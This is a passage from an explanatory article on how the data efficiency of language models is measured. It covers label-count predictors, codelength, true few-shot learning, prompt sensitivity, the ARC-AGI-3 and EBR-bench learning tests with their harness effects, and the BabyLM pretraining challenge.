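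To get from an area to a number of examples, Je and Raffel assume that the curve has the shape

f(n) = n^p, with p = (1 − AUC) / AUC

where n is now the position on the data axis, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The exponent follows from the fact that the area under n^p is 1/(p + 1). An area of 0.8, slightly above any they measured, gives p = 0.25. The model then makes 90% of the attainable gain at n = 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Since the axis is logarithmic, that corresponds to 5,000^0.656, or about 270 examples. On an ordinary axis it would have been about 3,300.

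For a more typical area of 0.5, the same calculation gives about 2,100 examples. An error of 0.086 in either direction changes the estimate to roughly 1,500 or 2,700, which is still accurate enough to save work. For a target of 90% of the attainable gain, Je and Raffel's method wasted 701 labels per task on average and needed one extra training run. Labelling all 5,000 examples at the outset wasted 2,602 labels. Adding labels in stages wasted none but took five extra runs.

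The equation has to be fitted again for each model. For Mistral 7B, this meant fine-tuning the model on the whole collection of tasks, which gave a slope of 0.797. The method also works less well on tasks where the model never gets near human accuracy. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and MedMCQA, a medical exam, Llama was still below about 75% of the human level after 10,000 examples.

### Codelength

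Yogatama and colleagues measure learning speed by how compactly a model can encode a dataset's labels. In their explanation, Alice and Bob both have the texts, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of labels using log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical copies of a model on that block. The model assigns a probability to each possible label in the next block, so Alice can use shorter codes for labels with higher probability. After each block, they retrain on everything sent so far, until Bob has all the labels.

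The ideal code for a label with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. A label that the model gave a 90% chance costs 0.15 bits, one that it gave an even chance costs 1 bit, and one that it gave a 1% chance costs 6.6 bits. The total for M blocks, S₁ to S_M, is

codelength = |S₁| log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | x; model trained on all earlier blocks)

where the sum runs over every text x and label y from the second block on. This is called online or prequential codelength. A model that learns early pays less for every later block, so quick learning gives a short code. Because the cost depends on probabilities, overconfident mistakes are expensive even for a model with good accuracy. And since Alice and Bob use each block to test the model before they train on it, they need no separate test set.

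Yogatama and colleagues applied this to BERT and an older pretrained network, ELMo, using MNLI and SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. Both networks needed around 40,000 labelled examples to get close to their final performance, which the researchers found surprisingly many for pretrained models. They then trained BERT on other labelled datasets, including two of questions and answers, before training it on SQuAD. Its final F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, rose only slightly, from 86.5 to 87.1, but its codelength fell from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits.

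So the codelength showed a large benefit that the final score did not, but much of that benefit came from a head start rather than faster learning. Plain BERT had no trained output layer for answering questions, so the researchers assigned its first block of 10,000 examples the flat-rate codelength. The version with extra training could predict that block straight away, and scored 62.9 before it had seen any SQuAD examples.

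The size of the blocks also matters. On MNLI, each block held 40,000 examples, and the first block was encoded at the flat rate. The MNLI codelength therefore does not reflect how quickly a model learned from its first 40,000 examples, even though most of the learning took place there.

### When more data reverses the ranking

Take two models, C and D, and a task with two possible labels. Alice sends the labels in blocks of 10, 90 and 900.

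| Block | C: bits per label | C: running total | D: bits per label | D: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 labels | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Next 90 | 0.6 | 64 | 0.9 | 91 |
| Next 900 | 0.3 | 334 | 0.25 | 316 |

Model C has the shorter code if the dataset has 100 labels, and model D does if it has 1,000. The models are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on how many labels the dataset happens to have.

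Whitney and colleagues found such reversals in real data. They compared three layers of ELMo as input for a small classifier that labels words by part of speech. The lowest layer had the shortest code with 461 examples but by far the longest with 474,838. Codelength also has no natural end point when some labels are unpredictable even in principle, because every further batch adds to the total however well the model has learned the task.

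Their remedy, surplus description length, counts only the cost above a tolerance ε:

surplus = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

where L(i) is the expected cost of a label after i examples. Once a model's loss has fallen to ε, further data adds nothing. With a tolerance of 0.3 bits, C's surplus is 10 × 0.7 + 90 × 0.3 = 34 bits and D's is 10 × 0.7 + 90 × 0.6 = 61, however many labels follow (assuming that neither model gets worse). If the data runs out before a model reaches the tolerance, the result is only a lower bound. In the ELMo comparison with 461 examples, all three surpluses were lower bounds, which is a useful warning that it was too early to choose a layer.

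Changing the tolerance can still reverse a ranking. At a tolerance of 0.25 bits, D's surplus is 66 bits, while C's has reached 84 and is still growing because its loss is 0.3 bits per label, above the tolerance. Whitney and colleagues make the ranking depend on a tolerance the user must state instead of on how much data happened to be collected. That seems better, but it doesn't produce one correct ranking of C and D.

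### The labelled examples that few-shot scores left out

All these measures depend on counting the examples correctly. In "few-shot" learning, where a model gets perhaps 5 to 50 examples, researchers often undercounted. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, point out that somebody has to choose the wording of the prompt and, for fine-tuning, also settings such as the length of training. Researchers commonly tried several options on a large set of labelled examples and kept the best, but reported only the handful of examples in the prompt or training set. An extreme case is CLIP, an image classification model known for its "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet, although its developers had tuned prompts and label names with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

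Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning. In *true* few-shot learning, every decision has to be made using only the few examples. To measure the difference, they tested nine models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. They gave the models five examples of each kind and had about a dozen prompts to choose from. One way they chose was cross-validation, in which they hid one of the five examples, prompted the model with the other four, measured the probability it gave the hidden answer, and repeated this for each example. They also tried choosing the prompt with the shortest codelength.

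Either way, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For all but the largest models, cross-validation beat a randomly picked prompt only about 56% of the time. Raising the number of examples to 40 didn't clearly help. The gap may be slightly overstated, because the "best" prompt was the one with the highest of a dozen noisy accuracy scores, and its lead was probably partly luck.

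Fine-tuning had the same problem. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, averaged 77.3 with 32 examples per task. When Perez and colleagues chose two of its training settings using only those 32 examples, it averaged 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the selection method. Picking the settings at random gave 73.9. Two earlier methods had published averages of 76.8 and 74.1, so ADAPET no longer improved on them. But their scores might also drop under the stricter rules, because it's unclear how their developers chose their designs.

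The obvious correction is to count every labelled example that influenced any decision. If a researcher uses 32 examples for training and 1,000 for choosing settings, the model should be compared with one trained on 1,032. Je and Raffel's predictor needs similar care because it uses 32 labels from the new task and an equation that depends on thousands of labels from each of 29 other tasks. Perez and colleagues treat learning with help from other tasks as a separate setting that shouldn't be compared directly with true few-shot learning.

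### Which examples, in what order, in what format?

Even when the labelled examples are counted honestly, a few-shot score depends heavily on details unrelated to the model's ability. *Order Matters* (2025) recounts findings that reordering the examples in a prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. On some tasks, models ranged from close to guessing to near the best published results, depending on the order. Format can matter as much. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites a gap of 76 points between prompts that differed only in details such as spacing, capitals and separators.

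Some of this instability comes from the scoring. Standard scoring of multiple-choice tests often compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options and ignores what it would write. For open questions, a program may look for exact wording and mark a correct paraphrase wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve versions of each prompt and had another language model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. With this scoring, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the twelve prompts fell from 28 percentage points to half a point on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

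They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. That seems right for average scores on these benchmarks, but individual answers are less stable. The average can stay the same even when a model gets different questions right. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all twelve prompts, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. This fits Sadrieh's results from four fine-tuned models, where 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the particular pairing of prompt and example, and no single wording was reliably best.

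The evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt is mixed. Sadrieh cites a study in which the spread across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat to 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Qin, Wang and colleagues compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and found that larger models, fine-tuned models and models given a few examples in the prompt were less sensitive. However, they measured how changing the prompt alters the contributions of groups of input words to the model's output, rather than how much accuracy changes.

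### Benchmarks designed for small samples

The remedy for luck in the choice of examples is to repeat the test with many small training sets and report the spread. If accuracy has a standard deviation of s across E training sets, an approximate 95% interval for the mean is

mean ± 1.96 s / √E

*FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) used simulations to work out how large E should be. Earlier studies had often used 1, 5 or 10 training sets, but in the simulations it took more than 60 before the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The FLEX benchmark therefore uses 90 per dataset. On a news dataset with one example per class, the accuracy of the paper's own model, UniFew, had a standard deviation of 13.4 points across training sets. With that much variation, five training sets would give an interval of about ±12 points, and even that is too narrow because the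 formula underestimates the uncertainty with so few sets. Using 90 gives about ±3.

FLEX also makes the training sets resemble real ones. The number of examples varies between classes, from one to five, and researchers get no extra labelled data for choosing settings. Every method gets the same 90 training sets, so researchers can compare two methods on each set. This removes much of the noise, because a bad set of examples usually lowers both methods' scores.

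*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) takes its 11 tasks from work that people would otherwise give to research assistants, such as spotting reports of drug side effects or unfair clauses in terms of service. Each task comes with 50 labelled examples, about as many as users of one classification tool were willing to label. The examples are drawn at random, so some classes may be missing. One task is to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, at least 27 of which have no example. Entrants also get the instructions written for human labellers and may search the web. The organisers withhold the test labels and score submitted predictions only once a week, which makes it hard to tune a system on the test set.

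GPT-3 averaged an F1 score of 0.627 on RAFT, compared with 0.735 for crowd workers. It scored 0.299 to their 0.607 on the banking messages, but was slightly ahead on legal rulings, where the workers lacked expertise. Within a year, a much smaller fine-tuned model called T-Few became the first to beat the crowd workers, scoring 75.8% according to *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022). RAFT has only one set of 50 examples per task, so unlike FLEX, it can't show how much of a score is luck. The labels for nine of its test sets are also public elsewhere, so a newer model's pretraining data may have included them.

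### Prompts with hundreds of examples

GPT-3's prompt held about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which usually limited in-context learning to a few dozen examples. Current models accept far longer inputs, so researchers can plot learning curves for in-context learning that extend to hundreds or thousands of examples.

For classification, adding examples usually helps and makes their order matter less. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found that random reordering had much less effect in long prompts. But grouping the examples by label did more harm as the prompt grew, and lowered accuracy by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples.

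Results differ for mathematics and other multi-step reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put up to 128 worked solutions in the prompt. Models without special training in reasoning, including one with 70 billion parameters, gained unreliably and often got worse. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mostly improved. Qwen3 14B scored 66% on geometry problems with 16 examples and 73% with 128. For both kinds of model, the order of the solutions mattered more as their number grew.

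Choosing the examples most similar to the question helped with the bank messages but hurt in geometry and number theory. Chung and colleagues suggest that problems that look alike can need different methods, so a similar-looking solution can mislead the model.

Performance sometimes rises and then falls as more examples are added to the prompt. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B got 76% on OpenBookQA with 256 examples and 73% with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance peaked and then declined in every model it tested, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. It also found that three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data while in-context learning got worse. These were mostly small open models, and the strongest current models may decline less.

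These measures are harder to apply when accuracy falls as examples are added, because a model can reach a threshold at 256 examples and be below it again at 512. When estimating their measures, Whitney and colleagues assume that loss never rises with more data. Where accuracy drops, Je and Raffel substitute the best accuracy reached with fewer examples, reasoning that a sensible user would use fewer. But finding where accuracy peaks takes further labelled examples, which count towards the total under Perez and colleagues' rule.

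## How is learning in an unfamiliar environment measured?

Researchers measure how a model learns an unfamiliar game or piece of software by counting its actions. They count actions rather than examples because the model has to produce its own data by trying things and seeing what happens, whereas in few-shot tests a researcher chooses the examples.

### Skill for a given amount of experience

The best-known tests of this kind grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks relative to its priors and its experience. Priors are what the system knows and can do before it starts on a task, and experience is the practice it then gets. Leaving out the finer details, the measure is an average over tasks of

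generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the practice covered.

Chollet objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a single task with enough data or enough hand-written knowledge. Suppose two programs each win 70% of their games of a card game, one after 20 games of practice and the other after 20 million. Only the first result gives any reason to think the program could learn another card game quickly. A program that won 70% with a strategy written by a programmer would give no such reason either.

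Nobody can quantify everything that a person or a language model already knows, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculation. To get around this, Chollet built tasks that need only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. In ARC-AGI-1, also from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the original.

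ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now close to solved. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 contest, in 2020, scored about 20%, and the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that Chollet co-founded, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

Some of that rise may reflect experience rather than efficiency. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third test, the foundation says it believes developers trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model correctly used the ARC colour code, treating 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

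### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply.

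Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player should have learned by then. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another, treating two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Pressing keys at random should win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, although the designers tolerated some luck on opening levels.

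Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 private games to test commercial models and another 55 for its yearly contest. It made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practicing on the public games would help less.

To check that people could solve the games, the foundation recruited nearly 500 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once. A game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two people finished all its levels.

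### Scoring by the number of actions

The score compares an AI agent's actions on each level with a human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a actions, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, its efficiency is 10/100 = 0.1 and its score is 0.1² = 1%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise agents that try things blindly until something works.

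In an official run, the agent that needs 100 actions would score zero, because the foundation saves money by stopping an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, here 50. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)² = 4%.

Later levels count for more of a game's score. In the paper's example of a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The overall result is the average across games.

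The scoring rules have changed once since launch. Under the original rules, described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and no level could score above 100%. In one level, an unlucky early choice could put that baseline out of reach however well the player did afterwards. A player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one also finished below 100%. In April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation made the median player the baseline and raised the maximum for a level to 115%, though a whole game still can't score above 100%. (The formula printed in the paper squares the maximum too, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) The changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

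ARC Prize bases the 100% human score on the median among only those players who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't affect it. On the public games, ARC Prize reports that players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). In one of these games, only two of 14 people finished. An average tester would therefore score far below 100%, and an AI agent that scores 100% has done much better than a typical person.

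### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the benchmark came out, no leading model reached 1%. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37% according to The Decoder.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually identified what an action did but failed to infer from it how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container the right way and then dip it to copy a target picture. In another, it finished the first level in 37 actions despite misinterpreting what a click did. The second level required the correct rule, and the model never recovered.

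Scores then rose quickly. They depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The provider's harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores under both harnesses for two later models, and under only the standard harness for Claude Fable 5.2.

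| Model | When | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

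All of these scores are for private games. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's table, where the harness isn't named, but the table's scores for the other recent models match their scores with the provider's harness.

GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience. In a run that scored 98.6% in the provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected before launch that AI agents would need far more exploration than people even on games they could solve. A middling score therefore probably reflects the share of levels a model could solve more than its efficiency on them. The total alone isn't enough to tell, because a score of 50% could also come from an agent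 that finishes every level with 41% more actions than the baseline.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in the provider's harness and 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, a gap of 37 points that is larger than most differences between models. With its reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The headline comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6's 7.8% therefore mixes a change of model with a change of harness.

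OpenAI had found an explanation in July. Its models write out private reasoning before they act, but the official harness deleted this reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, which comes from the harder private games.

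Chollet partly accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark, but considers a harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark unfair.

This distinction seems right. A model learns partly by remembering its own reasoning, and people remember theirs between moves. The provider's harness is therefore the better measure of how many actions a model needs. The standard harness partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself, though it treats all companies alike. A harness that includes strategies for these games is different, because its designers have done some of the learning.

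A team at Duke University built a harness of that kind while working with three of the public games. It lets a model run code to search the record of its past moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. Neither game was among the three the team had access to at the time, so the harness helped greatly on one new game and not at all on another. The Decoder instead presents the results as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper also concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and controls well enough, so its 0% on TR87 without the harness had some other cause.

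Later harnesses were more consistent. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the system scored 99% on the public games. But when the system scored below 80 on a game, they ran it again with the stronger model and kept the better result, so the figure is a poor measure of learning on a first attempt.

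### Thinking is free

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour or write software between two moves without lowering its score. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it execute code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote programs for navigation, combat and the guards' patrols, plus one that compared its predictions with what it saw. An agent that can simulate the game this way can try thousands of plans without using any actions. The human testers had neither a computer nor a scratch pad.

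People were still far cheaper than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

The fact that action counts ignore computation is a weak objection to using them to measure data efficiency. Data efficiency is about how much experience a learner needs, whatever it does with that experience, and few-shot measures ignore computation too. The objection is stronger against treating the score as a measure of intelligence. The amount of computation also affects how useful the result is. Thinking longer to save actions is well worth it in a laboratory where each experiment takes a week, but it may not be worth the money in a simulator that runs a thousand steps a second.

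Another limitation is that the move count combines learning the rules with applying them. If a level takes 20 moves for someone who knows the rules, one newcomer might spend 10 moves learning them and 20 completing the level, while another might learn them in 2 moves and then play clumsily for 28. Both would get the same score. The foundation estimates the smallest number of moves needed for each game, which could be used to roughly separate learning from execution, but the official score doesn't use this estimate.

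### Unequal priors

People and models start from different places, even when the games are restricted to core knowledge. The human testers had handled objects all their lives, and many had presumably played video games for years. They saw coloured pictures, while models usually get the grid as text. Models have been trained on much of the web, including descriptions of many games, but this didn't always help them. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 mistook the new games for Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games.

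A more worrying possibility is that a developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The model would then know the genre, even though it had never seen the private games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It also only tied with Fable 5 on Witness, though it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in games with common mechanics, but did worse than its predecessor in games that combined rules in less familiar ways.

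That pattern is consistent with training on the genre, as Ning says, but doesn't prove it, and nothing similar is known about later models. In Chollet's terms, such training adds to the experience in the denominator. A low action count, though accurate, would then overstate how efficiently the model learns in general.

### Ten rounds of a board game

ARC-AGI-3 games take people minutes to play, whereas *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether a model gets better at a task over many hours of practice, as a new employee would. The task is a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised how to play it well, and an experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the test once.

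The model gets the rulebook and plays ten times. It has to discover which 21 objectives earn points. It can keep a directory of notes between playthroughs, which matters because the software compresses the model's record of events whenever it grows too long. The model's score is the better of its last two playthroughs. The model is told this, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

A high final score could come from a model that was good at the game from the start. Epoch AI therefore also runs the model for only two playthroughs, tells it to score as high as possible at once, and subtracts:

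learning score = best of last two in a ten-playthrough run − best of two in a short run

If a model scores 8 and 11 at the end of the long run, and 5 and 7 in the short one, its learning score is 11 − 7 = 4 objectives. Taking the better of two results favours lucky playthroughs, but it does so for both runs. The measure misses anything a model learns in its first playthrough and uses in its second, because that also raises the short run's score.

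For comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its benchmark creators' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses. Two dropped out, and the best of the remaining 13 scored 21 out of 21. People can't forget what they have learned and start again, so their learning score is the gain from their first two playthroughs to their scored ones. They knew the first two didn't count, which could inflate the gain, although Epoch AI saw nobody deliberately play those games badly. The average is only a rough reference point because the group was small and several members were experienced players of such games.

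At first, models didn't learn. Their scores stayed roughly flat from one playthrough to the next, and in July 2026 their learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better note-taking.

GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply in September because the model exploited one card that made travel and fatigue, two of the game's main difficulties, largely irrelevant. The best human player had also exploited it. Epoch AI banned the card on the grounds that the benchmark should measure broad learning rather than the discovery of one trick. It reran several other leading models and found no significant change in their scores.

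The ban makes later scores more informative about play in general. But finding a powerful trick through practice is a kind of learning, and arguably the kind employers value most. The human scores also date from before the ban, which puts models at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. Even so, Epoch AI reports that leading models average above the median person and occasionally match the best.

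Generality Labs, an outside auditor that Epoch AI hired, had reviewed the first version in July. It praised the game as a test but doubted that the setup gave models a fair chance to learn. Models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditor suggested making models reorganise their notes, warning them before each compression, and allowing many more playthroughs. Epoch AI declined the first two suggestions because it wants to measure whether models can manage without this help. It had already started testing 18 playthroughs, and dropped them after they made little difference.

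Epoch AI's own data gives the auditor's doubt some support. Changing only how long the record could grow before compression moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, and Fable 5's by 11.9 in the opposite direction. Those shifts equal about 2.8 and 2.5 of the 21 objectives, as large as most of the learning gains reported in October. A learning score near zero therefore shows that a model didn't learn in this setup, but is weaker evidence that it can't learn.

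### A grammar book and a guessing game

Smaller tests control more tightly what a model could have learned beforehand. In MTOB, which Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues published in 2023, a model must translate Kalamang using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. A person who studied the same materials scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 translating from English, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. The best model of the time scored 44.7 and 45.8. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as the human learner.

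In 2024, Aycock and colleagues tested whether models learn a language from its grammar, as a linguist might, by separating a grammar book's example sentences from its explanations. Nearly all of the benefit came from the examples.

Benchmarks of "context learning" extend the idea to other kinds of material. CL-bench, from early 2026, has 1,899 tasks based on 500 long documents, such as the rules of an invented system or a manual for an unfamiliar product. The content is invented or altered so that a model can't answer from pretraining alone. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models first tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is mainly evidence that reading a document and learning to use it were still quite different abilities at the time.

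The number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum devised, reduces learning to almost nothing. The player sees one or more numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden rule, and guesses which others fit. If the examples are random draws from the numbers that fit, a rule that covers k numbers gives any particular set of n draws a probability of

(1 / k)ⁿ

Six numbers in the range are powers of two, from 2 to 64, and 50 are even, so the example 16 is 50/6, or about 8 times, as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, which is nearly enough to decide between the two rules. After only one example, the player has to rely on priors about which rules are plausible, including vague ones such as "numbers near 16".

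When researchers gave the game to people and to a GPT model, people generalised sensibly from a single example, while the model generalised poorly from one and needed more. The model favoured mathematical rules, whereas people also considered how close other numbers were to the example. One example doesn't determine a single correct answer, since 17 and 32 are both reasonable guesses after 16. The comparison therefore measures how closely a model's priors resemble human ones at least as much as how efficiently it learns.

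## How is data efficiency in pretraining measured?

Few-shot tests and tests on unfamiliar games count only the data a model gets after pretraining. To measure how much text pretraining itself requires, researchers train models, usually small ones, from scratch. Some fix the amount of text and compare different models' performance. Others fix a level of performance and work out how much more text an ordinary method would need to reach it. On a plot of performance against amount of text, the first approach measures the vertical gap between two learning curves, and the second measures the horizontal gap.

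### A budget of 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits every entrant in a track to the same amount of training data, as Linzen had proposed. Models can learn from at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), 100 million words is more than a child hears by the age of 13, while leading commercial models train on trillions.

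The organisers supply a corpus of mostly conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. Entrants had to use this corpus in 2023, but since 2024 they can use their own text as long as the total stays within the budget.

At first, entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked. Since 2025, the organisers have also capped the number of words a model processes, counting repeats, at 100 million in Strict-Small and a billion in Strict, which allows ten passes over a full-sized corpus. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that they added the cap because children don't hear the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times, and because unlimited passes favoured groups with more computing power.

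### Which sentence is more probable?

One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. A pair that tests agreement between subject and verb might be:

- The toys on the shelf are red.
- The toys on the shelf is red.

The model assigns each sentence in a pair a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, and it gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability. Random guessing scores 50%. The two sentences share almost all their words, so the rarity of those words has little effect on the result. The test needs no prompt or fine-tuning, which suits very small models.

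EWoK, a test of world knowledge, compares probabilities in a similar way. In 2024 most entries scored close to 50% on it, and the best scored 58.4%. Many entrants had originally reported scores of 60% to 70%, because the software always picked the same option when a model gave both options equal probability. Once the organisers broke ties at random, most of those scores fell to between 50% and 60%.

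Other tests come from GLUE and SuperGLUE. For these, the organisers fine-tune each model on labelled examples that don't count towards the word budget. When they tried prompting the models instead, the models scored at about chance. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of pretraining. One of the fine-tuning tasks is MNLI, so part of a BabyLM score comes from an i.i.d. test with known annotation artifacts.

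Human likeness has had a separate score since 2025. It reflects, for example, whether people take longer to read words to which a model assigns low probability, and whether a model learns words in roughly the same order as children. The organisers reveal some tests only shortly before the deadline, to limit tuning to them. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the late addition in 2026 was the English part of Global PIQA, a test of common sense.

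### What won and what failed

The winner in 2023, ELC-BERT, was a modified version of LTG-BERT, a network designed for small corpora. Several of the organisers later found that LTG-BERT did about as well without the modifications. The table gives average scores on the language tests for the next two rounds. The tests changed between those rounds, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

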